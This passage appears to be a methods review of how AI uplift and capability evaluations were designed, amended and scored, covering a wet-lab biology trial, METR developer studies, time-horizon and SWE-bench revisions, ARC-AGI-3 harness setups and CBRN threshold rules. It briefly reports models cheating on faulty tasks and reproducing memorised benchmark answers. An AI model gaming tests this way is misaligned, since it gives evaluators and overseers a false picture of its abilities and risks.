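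Outside forecasters were also too optimistic. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions. The median forecast was 12% completion without AI and 27% with it. Hong and colleagues cite these figures just before stating that they needed 75 people per arm, but at those rates a trial with 90% power needs 115 to 118 per arm, depending on the version of the sample-size formula.

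The forecasts also came too late to affect the design, because Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, first approached the forecasting team in August 2025. If the trial's designers had asked earlier, the superforecasters' predictions would have been the most useful. Their median forecasts of 8% and 16% were closest to the actual rates, and a trial based on them would have needed about 280 people per arm.

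### The post-hoc estimate of a 1.4-fold gain

Because so few people completed the core tasks, Hong and colleagues used a Bayesian model that combines all five tasks. They assumed that AI has similar effects on different tasks, so that evidence from cell growing, which many people passed, could inform estimates for tasks that few passed. They also allowed for differences in skill between participants. For a typical task of this kind, they estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success by 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive.

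This analysis is a sensible use of the data, and better than treating 4 against 5 as the trial's only finding. But it is exploratory, because the team decided on it after seeing that the planned analysis had little power, and then selected among four models by how well each predicted held-out data. The chosen model scored only slightly better than a version that did not share information between tasks (−309.0 against −310.8). Pooled estimates were similar across the models, but estimates for individual tasks differed.

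Five tasks are also a small sample for a claim about a typical task. The model includes the virus production result at the lowered threshold, so its effect on the 1.42 figure is unknown.

Active Site's plain-language summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, makes the exploratory result look firmer by stating, directly after the primary result, that the best estimate of uplift lies between 0.69 and 2.4 times. That interval comes from the post-hoc model, and the one for the registered outcome is wider, from 0.24 to 2.62.

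Hong and colleagues also report that the AI arm did better at 21 of 22 steps within the tasks. The steps are not independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has passed the earlier ones. For virus production, the step analysis also used a looser threshold of 5% instead of the registered 25% on the same measure, and the arms were level at 25%.

The best evidence that AI helped comes from the cell-growing task, where the AI arm succeeded about six days sooner on average (p = 0.02). Together, the results make a modest benefit more likely than none, but a new trial would have to confirm it.

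### What the null result says about risk

A non-significant result from a trial with low power can still rule out very large effects. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in completion runs from 9.9 points lower with AI to 6.9 points higher. That excludes the 21.6-point gain the trial was designed to detect and the company's 15-point threshold in the first invented trial. When the effect is expressed as a ratio, the upper limit is 2.62, which excludes the fivefold gain that Vaccaro and colleagues give as an example of concern, but not a doubling.

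A company could therefore claim that these models did not give these novices a large advantage within eight weeks, but not that they gave no advantage at all. The trial was designed to show superiority and had no preset limit below which an effect would count as negligible, so anyone who chooses a limit now does so knowing the result.

The floor effect weakens the claim further, since a wider gap might have appeared with more time. The METR post adds that participants may not have used the models' full capabilities, noting that 40% of the AI arm never uploaded an image. However, participants who used the models more did not do significantly better at growing cells. The trial supplied the equipment and materials, which a novice outside the trial would have to obtain.

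The models are the main reason not to apply the result today. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) re-examined the AI arm's transcripts and notebooks. The original coding showed that 56 participants had requested the correct materials for assembling DNA but only 12 had passed. This suggested that most failed at the practical work. But many had requested several options, and the notebooks showed that only 29 then used the right materials and a suitable method. Of those 29, 41% passed, compared with 21% of the original 56.

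This recoding also changed the measure after the results were known, and it does not alter how many people passed. But it suggests that bad advice from the models caused some of the failures. Joe Torres, another senior author of the trial, gave a similar explanation in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, saying that the models often gave plausible but wrong answers. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes. If wrong advice was a main obstacle, a repeat of the trial could find a larger effect.

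*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) studied novices who answered biology problems on a computer, without doing laboratory work. Those with AI were roughly four times as accurate as those without, according to *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on this study and the trial. This result is compatible with the trial's, since answering a question correctly is only part of completing a procedure, but together they show how much conclusions about uplift depend on the task.

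Parry and colleagues measured how much the null result changed forecasters' estimates of the probability that a human-caused outbreak in 2028 would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion in damage. Of the 65 who answered again after learning the trial's result, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. That small reduction seems about right for a trial that ruled out a large effect of mid-2025 models but had little chance of detecting a moderate one.

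## AI studies whose participants, pay or instructions changed

The biology trial assigned everyone to an arm at the start, so none of its amendments could change who took part. Two other studies of people working with AI recruited over a longer period. In one, the researchers changed the pay and instructions for the second batch of participants. In the other, more and more of the people the researchers wanted to recruit were unwilling to work without AI.

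### A second wave with new pay and instructions

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied scalable oversight, the search for ways people can check AI systems that know more than they do. In the second of their two experiments, 106 freelancers in the UK each answered 48 hard two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each one, they read an answer written by GPT-4, researched it online for about 20 minutes, and then stated how probable each choice was. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, and participants knew that it was right most of the time but not always. About half of them also received research guidelines from GPT-4, a list of things to look up to test its answer. The experiment was meant to find out whether these guidelines helped.

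The preregistration planned two waves, of 70 and 36 people. Only 67 people finished the first, so the team recruited 39 for the second. Between the waves, the team decided that the instructions and incentives had been inadequate and changed them for everyone in wave 2, with or without guidelines:

| | Wave 1 | Wave 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic pay | $17.50 per question | The same, plus $20 for studying the instructions |
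| Bonus | $100 for explaining their reasoning | $15 per correct answer, on 45 questions |
| Explaining their reasoning | Optional | Required |
| Participants with nothing left to research | Use the rest of the 20 minutes to check the AI's claims | May stop early |
| 20-minute timer | Starts before reading the question | Starts after reading the question and the AI's answer |

With the new bonus, someone who got 74% of the 45 questions right would earn about $500 on top of $840 in basic pay.

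Recchia and colleagues say they had planned none of these changes when wave 1 began, but they call only the new incentives an explicit deviation from the preregistration. The preregistration probably didn't specify the wording of the instructions, so the new wording would be what Willroth and Atherton call an unregistered step. Whether a change is a deviation or an unregistered step is a poor guide to its importance, since telling people how to use their research time could affect accuracy as much as paying them for it. Recchia and colleagues don't say whether they had compared the two groups' results before making the changes.

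The team widened the eligibility criteria for their first experiment under a rule written in advance. They had planned to recruit people who had taken an earlier reasoning test and had no professional experience in medicine or law. If too few registered, they would accept any UK user of the recruitment site Prolific with a 97% approval rating. After a 20-person pilot and very high dropout from the initial test, they switched to the wider criteria and excluded the pilot participants from the main sample of 192.

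### Combining the two waves

In wave 1, participants with the guidelines were less accurate than those without (72% against 74%). In wave 2 they were slightly more accurate (75% against 74%). Recchia and colleagues tested two other outcomes as well, the final probability that participants gave to the correct answer and how much that probability had risen since they first saw the question, both measured in log odds. The first three columns of p-values below come from the paper, and the last two are approximate calculations from its results:

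| Outcome | Wave 1 | Wave 2 | Everyone pooled | Waves combined | Difference between waves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.027 | 0.54 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Final probability | 0.029 | 0.83 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Rise in probability | 0.018 | 0.87 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

The "waves combined" column uses the inverse normal method described earlier. The planned sizes of 70 and 36 give weights of √(70/106), or 0.813, and √(36/106), or 0.583. For accuracy, the two-sided p-values correspond to z-scores of −2.21 in wave 1 and +0.61 in wave 2, where a minus sign means that the guidelines made people less accurate. The combined score is

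0.813 × (−2.21) + 0.583 × 0.61 = −1.44

which gives a two-sided p-value of 0.15.

The calculation has to keep the sign of each effect. An analyst who combined the two p-values without noticing that the effects went in opposite directions would get a score of 2.15 and a p-value of 0.03. Whether the weights use planned or actual sizes matters less here, since weights based on the 67 and 39 people who finished would give 0.17. Planned sizes are still better, because the number of people who finish a wave could depend on how the wave is going.

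The team did not plan to use this method, so the calculation is only a check on the preregistered analysis, which pooled all 106 people. Pooling was reasonable because each wave had its own random assignment and the total sample stayed at 106, so changing the pay and instructions did not make useless guidelines more likely to appear to have an effect. Testing the waves separately does increase that chance, as in the second invented trial. The wave 1 p-value for accuracy is 0.054 after doubling it to allow for the two tests.

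One preregistered secondary analysis, a model of individual answers, did find that participants with the guidelines improved less during the task across both waves (p = 0.010). Its estimate of the gap, 0.16 in log odds, is almost the same as the 0.17 in the simpler test of the same outcome, but its standard error is 0.060 instead of about 0.094. The model allows some participants to be more confident than others, but assumes that the guidelines and the research shift everyone's confidence by the same amount, so it probably overstates how much independent information one person's 48 answers provide. The simpler test was the primary analysis and is safer to rely on.

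None of these analyses supports using the guidelines. The team had designed the experiment to detect an improvement of about 8 percentage points in accuracy, but the pooled 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 3 points worse to 1 point better.

### Why one significant wave is not enough

The harm from the guidelines was significant in wave 1 and absent in wave 2, but this doesn't establish that the new pay and instructions removed it. Recchia and colleagues say the changes may have influenced the results, but add that wave 2 was smaller and had less power. An analyst would have to compare the effects in the two waves directly to find out whether the effect of the guidelines changed.

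The evidence that the waves differed is weak. The reported p-values and spreads imply that the guidelines lowered accuracy by about 2.8 points in wave 1 and raised it by about 1.1 in wave 2, with standard errors of about 1.2 and 1.8. The effects differ by 3.9 points, with a combined standard error of about 2.2, which gives a z-score of 1.8 and a p-value of about 0.07. That p-value is approximate because the paper rounds average accuracy to whole percentage points, and calculating the effects from the rounded averages instead gives 0.17. Rounding matters less for the other two outcomes, for which the p-value is about 0.15.

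Mixed results are common even when the effect is the same in both waves. Suppose the guidelines really lowered accuracy by 2.8 points in each. Wave 1 would produce a significant result about 60% of the time and the smaller wave 2 about a third of the time, so exactly one of them would be significant slightly more than half the time. The study also has little power to compare the waves. Their effects would have to differ by about 6 points for it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

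Even a clear difference would not have identified the cause, because the team changed several things at once and did not randomly assign people to waves. Recchia and colleagues suggest that the new terms may have led everyone to do more thorough research, which could have masked the harm. But accuracy without the guidelines was 74% in both waves, and few people in wave 2 spent more than the suggested 20 minutes on a question.

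A team can test whether pay matters by randomizing it within a wave. Recchia and colleagues did something similar in their first experiment by telling only half the participants about a possible £6 bonus. Knowing about the bonus had no significant effect on accuracy, but this is weak evidence about bonuses worth hundreds of dollars, because the £6 bonus was small and participants were unlikely to win it.

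### METR's two developer experiments

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, report an experiment in which METR paid 16 developers $150 an hour to do 246 tasks on open-source software projects. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average and chose the tasks themselves. They described each task and forecast how long it would take with and without AI before a random draw decided whether they could use AI for it. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, although the developers believed afterwards that it had saved them 20% of their time.

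Early in the study, Becker and colleagues changed how they randomized tasks. They had assigned 25 tasks with a more elaborate random scheme meant to increase statistical power, but the developers' task lists were too short for it, so they switched to a simulated coin flip. They disclose the switch and report a 20% slowdown when those 25 tasks are excluded.

The paper by Becker and colleagues originally listed 20 factors that might explain the slowdown. A revised version added a 21st, that developers who rely heavily on AI may have been less likely to sign up. Nobody had raised this during recruitment, but one participant said afterwards that they would probably not take part again because they did not want to do half their work without AI.

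In August 2025, METR began a second experiment with newer AI tools and reduced the pay to $50 an hour. Ten of the original developers returned, and 47 new ones joined. Together they provided data on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) gives these estimates of how AI changed the time a task took:

| Group | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
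| Second experiment, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second experiment, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Neither of the later estimates is statistically significant by itself, but each differs significantly from the first, with p-values of roughly 0.02 for the returning developers and 0.03 for the new ones if the estimates are independent. In the guidelines study, by contrast, one wave's result was significant but the difference between the waves was not.

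The difference between the two experiments does not measure how much the tools improved. Ten of the original 16 developers took part in the second experiment, and the table does not give their result from the first. Many of the new developers also worked on smaller and less mature projects. Becker and colleagues had suggested that large, mature projects were one reason AI slowed people down, so AI might have been expected to help the new developers more. Their estimated gain was smaller than that of the returning developers, although the difference between these two groups is not statistically significant.

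### Missing developers and missing tasks

METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data only very weak evidence of how much, mainly because the people and tasks likely to benefit most were missing from the study. A growing share of developers did not want to do half their work without AI, so some refused to join or dropped out. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

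A single task of that kind can greatly change the estimated time saving. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take 2 hours without AI and 5% less with it, and one that takes 20 hours without AI and 2 with it. AI cuts the total from 40 hours to 21, a saving of about 48%. METR's method gives each task equal weight regardless of length, so it would estimate a saving of about 23%. If the developer withholds the long task, both figures fall to 5%.

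The 5% would be a correct estimate for the tasks the developer submitted. Withholding a task before the random draw leaves the two conditions comparable, so no check of the randomization would reveal a problem, and recruiting more developers who behave the same way would only make the estimate more precise. The estimand has changed, however, and now covers only the tasks that developers are willing to do without AI.

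Unlike losses before random assignment, losses after it can make the conditions unequal. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they were assigned to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If people abandon the tasks that prove hardest without AI, working without AI will look faster than it is. Adjusting for the developers' forecasts removes only part of this bias. In the first experiment, developers had left 7 assigned tasks unfinished without AI and 6 with it.

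METR lists several other problems, which it considers less serious. Some developers produced work of different quality with AI, and some found it hard to report their time because they did other work while an AI agent was running. METR also thinks the pay cut contributed to the selection, but its interviews and surveys suggest that higher expectations of AI were the main cause. The experiment can't separate the two effects, since pay and expectations changed at about the same time.

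Most of these problems would make AI look less useful than it is, so METR considers its estimates a likely lower bound on the speed-up. It also says that selection seems to affect only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias. A safety evaluation with the same selection problem would understate the risk, because it would miss the people and tasks with the most uplift.

AI also changes which tasks people choose to do. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) gives the example of an engineer who, before AI, writes four documents and four pieces of code in an eight-hour day, spending an hour on each. AI then halves the time for code, and the engineer writes four documents and eight pieces of code in the same time. The old set of tasks would now take 6 hours instead of 8, a gain of 33%. The new set would have taken 12 hours without AI instead of 8, a gain of 50%. Under simple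 assumptions, the gain in the value of the work lies between the two. In METR's second example, AI makes a task five times as fast instead of twice, and the range is 67% to 200%. An experiment that lets developers choose their own tasks may therefore measure something different each year, even if they submit every task.

### An outside estimate of the missing gains

In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an independent analyst writing as TFD used METR's public data to explore how much the selection might matter. TFD estimated a 6% speed-up across all the developers in the second experiment. The estimate was 12% for tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten by at least an hour, and 5% for the rest. The developer who seemed to benefit most had an estimated speed-up of 25%.

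TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing, and that the missing ones resembled those with the largest gains in the data. Averaging the observed and assumed effects gave a speed-up of about 20%. TFD presents this as a rough exercise that deliberately leans towards large gains. It used the one-hour cut-off partly because that produced a bigger difference.

The true gain could be more than 20%, however, because some of the missing tasks may have had far larger gains than any group in the data, as the developer's example of 20 hours against 2 suggests. But half is probably too high for the share of missing tasks, since METR's figure of 30% to 50% is the share of developers who withheld some tasks. If 40% of developers each withheld a quarter of their tasks, and everyone had the same number, only 10% of the tasks would be missing. Settling this would require a record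 of the tasks developers chose not to submit.

### Redesigning the experiment

METR is considering six other ways to measure the effect of AI on developers. Each avoids some of the selection but has a cost:

| Approach | Advantage | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay | Better compliance | More money for each hour of work |
| Observing developers' normal work | Nobody has to give up AI | No comparison without AI |
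| Questionnaires | Cheap and quick | People misjudge their own gains |
| Tasks chosen by the researchers | Developers can't withhold tasks | Less like real work |
| Tests of AI agents alone | No participants needed | No direct measure of human productivity |
| Assigning whole developers to work with or without AI | Less selection of tasks | More refusals and less power |

Observation can also overstate the time AI saves, as Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, explains in a study of engineers' output. Epoch had no comparison group working without AI, so it used language models to estimate how long the work would have taken by hand. These estimates give an upper bound on the time saved because, without AI, the engineers would have built less or built something different.

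Experiments that forbid AI are also likely to become more expensive as AI improves. At $50 an hour, the task that takes 2 hours with AI and 20 without would cost $100 and $1,000 respectively. For safety evaluations, having researchers choose the tasks seems the most promising option, because the danger under study determines which tasks matter. Researchers chose the tasks in the biology trial this way. People can still refuse to join, but they can't remove the tasks they expect AI to help with most.

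METR's next result came from a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April (METR, 2026). The median respondent thought that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording of the question, and had made them 3 times as fast. Respondents estimated in retrospect that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. METR's first experiment, which was under way that month, found that AI slowed developers down, but it measured time instead of value and studied different people.

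The survey did not require anyone to give up AI, but it has its own selection problem, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. METR examined the seven respondents who reported the largest gains, was able to check public work for two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group, possibly because they knew how far developers had overestimated the benefits of AI in the first experiment.

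In July 2026, METR researcher Kwa (2026) analyzed Anthropic's report that its staff were merging 8 times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Under several economic models, Kwa calculated that AI coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output. The calculation assumes that a line of code is as useful as before, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion. The size of the speed-up remains uncertain because neither this estimate nor the survey replaces a randomized comparison.

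### Changes that no amendment log would record

An amendment log for the guidelines study would contain everything a reader needs to separate the two waves, because the researchers made all the changes themselves on a known date. A log for METR's experiments would list the pay cut and the wider range of projects, but not developers' growing unwillingness to work without AI, which METR did not decide and which had no date. If METR had kept the pay at $150 an hour and recruited from the same projects, the log might have been empty even though the population had changed.

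Stratified analyses and combination tests require knowing when a change happened, but willingness to work without AI can fall gradually and at different times for different people. Comparing participants' years of experience or project sizes would not reveal this decline, because two equally experienced developers may differ greatly in how much they depend on AI.

METR learned about the withheld tasks by asking developers. A team that wants to measure such a shift can record, throughout recruitment, how many people it invites, how many refuse and why. It can also ask developers to list all their upcoming tasks, with forecasts, before they decide which to submit. In METR's first experiment, developers' forecasts were a poor guide to the size of AI's effect, but AI slowed them less on the tasks where they expected it to help most. Comparing the forecasts for submitted and withheld tasks would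 therefore give some indication of what the experiment was missing.

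## Model tests and company risk rules revised during use

Evaluators who test models alone have no participants who might refuse to work without AI, but they still revise their task suites. Strong models soon solve most of the tasks in a suite, and some of the tasks they still fail turn out to be faulty. Revising the suite can change a model's score even when the model stays the same.

### METR's time-horizon suite

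METR measures a model's ability by its 50% time horizon, the length of task on which the model succeeds half the time. It defines length by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains the calculation. METR fits a curve to each model's results with two parameters, a horizon h and a slope β. The model is then expected to succeed with probability p on tasks of length

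h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

When p is 50%, this length is h. When p is 80% and β is 1, it is a quarter of h, so a model with a 50% horizon of 320 minutes has an 80% horizon of 80 minutes. A risk rule that includes a horizon in hours must therefore also specify the success rate.

In January 2026, METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, generally because a description was confusing, the scoring contained errors or models could easily cheat. That leaves 102 unchanged tasks, fewer than half of the new suite. METR also moved to different testing software and re-estimated 14 of its 33 models. It lists both estimates for seven of them:

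| Model | Old horizon (minutes) | New horizon (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Progress now looks faster because the older models' horizons fell and the newer models' rose. The estimated doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. METR describes this as 20% faster progress, but annual growth rises by more than that, from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold. METR fitted the two trends to slightly different sets of models, but that doesn't seem to explain the change, since a rough fit to the seven models in the table gives doubling times of about 174 days before the revision and 138 after.

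The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days. This is weak evidence that the trend is stable, because METR did not rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 and used the same old estimates for them in both versions.

Evaluators have to run old and new models on the same version of a test suite, because mixing versions can give a result that neither version supports. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 2.1 times GPT-5's on the old suite and 1.5 times on the new one. Comparing GPT-5's old figure with Opus 4.5's new one would give a ratio of 2.3.

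Rerunning a model also helps show which change mattered. With the old software, the new tasks raised o3's horizon from 94 minutes to 116, and switching to the new software then raised it only to 119. On the old tasks, the same switch lowered o3's horizon from 94 minutes to 78. METR attributes most of the overall changes to the tasks and to random variation between runs.

In March 2026, METR corrected its curve fitting, which had mistakenly included a penalty term. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, and earlier models' by less, although the tasks and the models' answers stayed the same. A 20% cut would reduce a horizon of 320 minutes to 256. If a company had promised extra safeguards at a horizon of five hours (300 minutes), a model like Opus 4.5 could have been below the limit at 289 minutes, above it at 320, and below it again five weeks later.

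Such corrections matter more as models approach the top of the suite, because few tasks remain to separate them. The new suite has 31 tasks that take a person at least eight hours, up from 14, but METR timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the enlarged suite as nearly saturated.

### Two coding benchmarks that OpenAI stopped recommending

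SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from open-source software projects. A model must change a program's code, and hidden tests check whether the change works. OpenAI released the set in August 2024, after experts had filtered out problems with faulty descriptions or tests. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out why, the company audited 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. In one case, the hidden tests required a function name that the problem description never mentioned, so correct solutions that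 used another name failed.

About 82 of the 500 problems were therefore faulty, leaving 418 sound ones. A model that solved every sound problem and failed every faulty one would score 83.6%, and the best models were already close to that limit. The 59.4% figure applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, all of which o3 had trouble with. Such an audit is good at finding tests that reject correct work, but it will miss many tests that accept incorrect work.

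OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers. It had GPT-5 question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about each problem, and all three could reproduce the original fix or exact wording from the description for some problems. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. Running old and new models on the same version of the test does not correct for this, because the newer models may have seen more of the answers.

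OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. On its 731 public tasks, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, classed 200 as broken, while a separate group of engineers put the number at 249. OpenAI retracted its recommendation on 8 July 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*, less than five months after making it.

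A score of 80.3% means about 587 passes. If the engineers were right that 249 tasks were broken, only 482 were sound, so at least 105 passes came from broken tasks. Some of those tasks had tests that accepted incomplete work, and others may have had strict tests that models passed by guessing or remembering the expected answer. This audit covered both faults that raise the score and faults that lower it, so it supports a stronger conclusion than the earlier one did, namely that the score is inaccurate, though it could be too high or too low.

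Other evaluators still report SWE-bench Verified, with changes of their own. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* labels the benchmark as flawed and uses the 484 problems that work on Epoch's systems. It also notes that Epoch significantly upgraded its testing software in February 2026. A reader who compares Epoch scores from before and after the upgrade may mistake the effect of better software for progress in the model.

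### ARC-AGI-3 and the setup around a model

A test's result also depends on the harness, the software that controls what a model sees, which tools it has and what it remembers between steps. ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, places models in simple games without telling them the rules or the goal. When the test launched in March 2026, its official leaderboard used the same instructions for every model and allowed no custom harnesses. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that all the leading models scored below 1% at launch.

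ARC Prize wanted to measure a model's general ability without help from software people had written for a particular game. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a handmade harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* describes a dispute over the test's official harness. OpenAI objected that the harness put its models at a disadvantage by discarding their reasoning after every action. ARC Prize replied that a standard setup makes comparisons fair. It now recognises two setups: the standard one, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep, and a "provider adapter", which uses the developer's own tools for preserving reasoning and condensing long histories. ARC Prize says the two answer different questions and reports their results separately.

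| Model | Standard or official setup | Developer's setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

OpenAI, not ARC Prize, ran the table's GPT-5.6 Sol test, using its own settings. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports both results for the later model. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that ARC Prize published them on the day GPT-6 Astra launched. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, points out that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% only with the special setup.

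Suppose a company had promised new safeguards for any model that scored at least 85%. GPT-6.2 Astra would meet the threshold in one setup and miss it in the other. If the promise did not specify the setup, the company could look at both scores and then choose which one counted.

The standard setup is better for comparing developers, but it can understate what a customer could do with the developer's own tools. A safety evaluation should therefore give more weight to the stronger adapter setup. Cost is no reason to prefer the standard setup here, since ARC Prize spent $19,000 testing GPT-6 Astra with the adapter and $26,000 without it. However, the adapter scores are too close to the maximum to show whether GPT-6.2 improved on GPT-6, while the standard scores still show a gain.

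Another choice in the scoring formula affects whether a model reaches a threshold. The score for each level of a game is the human's number of actions divided by the model's, squared and capped at 100%. A model that takes ten times as many actions as the human gets 1%. A model that finished every level with the same efficiency and scored 70.3% would have used about 19% more actions than the human. The human in this formula is the second-best of ten first-time players, so comparing models with the median player would raise many scores without any change to the games or the models.

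### Two failed quality gates in a study of AI judges

Some teams also set thresholds for the quality of the test itself. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) studied whether AI judges, which are models that check answers, notice when an answer cites a document that a later one has replaced. The work included a case study of rooftop-solar rules in India, for which an AI pipeline had produced the answer key.

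The plan set two quality gates for the case study. Human reviewers had to agree with at least 95% of a sample of answers marked correct in the answer key, and the automatic scorer had to agree with a person on at least 95% of replies. Reviewers accepted only 23 of 40 answers (57%), and the scorer agreed with a person on 35 of 50 replies (70%). The team then replaced both gates with a commitment to report these figures.

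When it made this change, the team had seen the results of the human audit and of a pilot on separate development cases. It had not run any model on the test items, so it could not have been reacting to the judges' test scores, but it knew that both gates had failed. Bad luck can't explain failures this large, since the 95% confidence intervals run from 42% to 71% for the answer key and from 56% to 81% for the scorer. A narrow miss would have been easier to excuse, because a key that was exactly 95% correct would have fewer than 38 correct answers in a sample of 40 about a third of the time.

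The same amendment relaxed the rule for keeping cases. The team dropped 18 of the 60 cases because the reviewers had reached a different outcome from the key. The original rule would also have dropped cases where the outcome matched but the supporting clauses differed, leaving only six. The new rule kept those cases, so the final test set had 42.

Because Shah and colleagues disclosed all this and analysed the smaller sets as well, readers can see which findings depend on the changes. The team compared AI judges that had a record of replaced documents with a simple lookup in the same record. It subtracted the share of correct answers that each flagged from the share of errors that each caught:

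| Cases included | Gemma 4 26B minus lookup | Qwen 2.5 14B minus lookup |
|---|---|---|
| All 42 | −45 points | −11 points |
| Without answers known to be flawed | −47 points | −12 points |
| The 6 allowed by the original rule | −50 points | +17 points |

Gemma did worse than the lookup in every set. The difference was significant with all 42 cases included (p = 0.043 after correction for multiple tests), but not after the team removed the answers it knew to be flawed (p = 0.083). Whether Qwen did better or worse than the lookup depends on which rule the team used, but six cases are too few to support either conclusion.

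The team kept the scorer because it had followed the written rule in all 15 disagreements with the human, and concluded that the rule was hard for people to apply. This may be right, but a gate is meant to prevent a team from making that kind of judgement after a failure. The team did publish results under looser scoring rules, and the choice of rule made a large difference. When Gemma was shown both versions of a clause, it caught 24% of errors if it had to give the right reason and 76% if any objection counted.

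Reporting the failed gate did not make the answer key more accurate, so Shah and colleagues treat the case study as purely descriptive. Their main study instead uses a publisher's own record of replaced documents, and none of its results depend on the faulty key. The team dated the plan and its amendments but kept them in a private repository, so readers have to rely on the commit times the team later released.

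### Amazon's two-part rule

A company that uses a threshold to decide whether to release a model also needs a rule for what to do when the model exceeds it. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, by Amazon researchers and outside specialists, describes such a case. The study set minimum and maximum levels of expertise for its participants, and experts scored each participant's work on several measures without knowing whether that participant had used the model.

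The study made two comparisons. One was between people who had the model from the start and people who did not have it. The other was between the same people's work before and after they received the model. To count as material uplift, the gain on at least one measure had to satisfy two conditions in both comparisons:

- It had to be statistically significant at the 5% level after a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests.
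- It had to be at least 10% of the measure's range, which is 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

Requiring all of this at once makes real uplift easier to miss. If the true gain is exactly at the minimum, the estimate falls below it about half the time, as with the 15-point rule in the first invented trial. Here two estimates have to reach 10 points, and if they were independent, both would do so about a quarter of the time.

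Correcting for multiple tests makes a gain even harder to detect. Suppose individual scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, and the study compares 45 people who have the model with 90 who do not. A gain of 10 points would give a p-value of about 0.006. That is below 0.05, but the cut-off for 20 tests would be 0.0025, so the gain would not be statistically significant.

The study found material uplift in one of four domains. It is unclear whether the researchers applied the rule as written, because the rule requires both comparisons to be significant and the text on that domain describes only the first as significant. The paper also gives two versions of the overall decision rule. One requires only material uplift, while the other also requires the model to exceed several additional criteria. Both versions give the same result in this study because the domain with material uplift also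 met the other criteria, but they could give different results in a future study.

Amazon retrained the model and updated its content filters, then retested it with the same framework. The paper says the model no longer exceeded the thresholds but gives no figures for the retest, such as the number of participants or the size of the remaining gain.

These figures matter even if the thresholds stay the same. In the example above, a retest with a quarter as many people would need a gain of about 22 points to reach significance, so a model that provided twice the uplift considered material would probably be declared below the threshold. A result just over the limit in the first test could also fall below it in the retest by chance, even if the safeguards had not improved.

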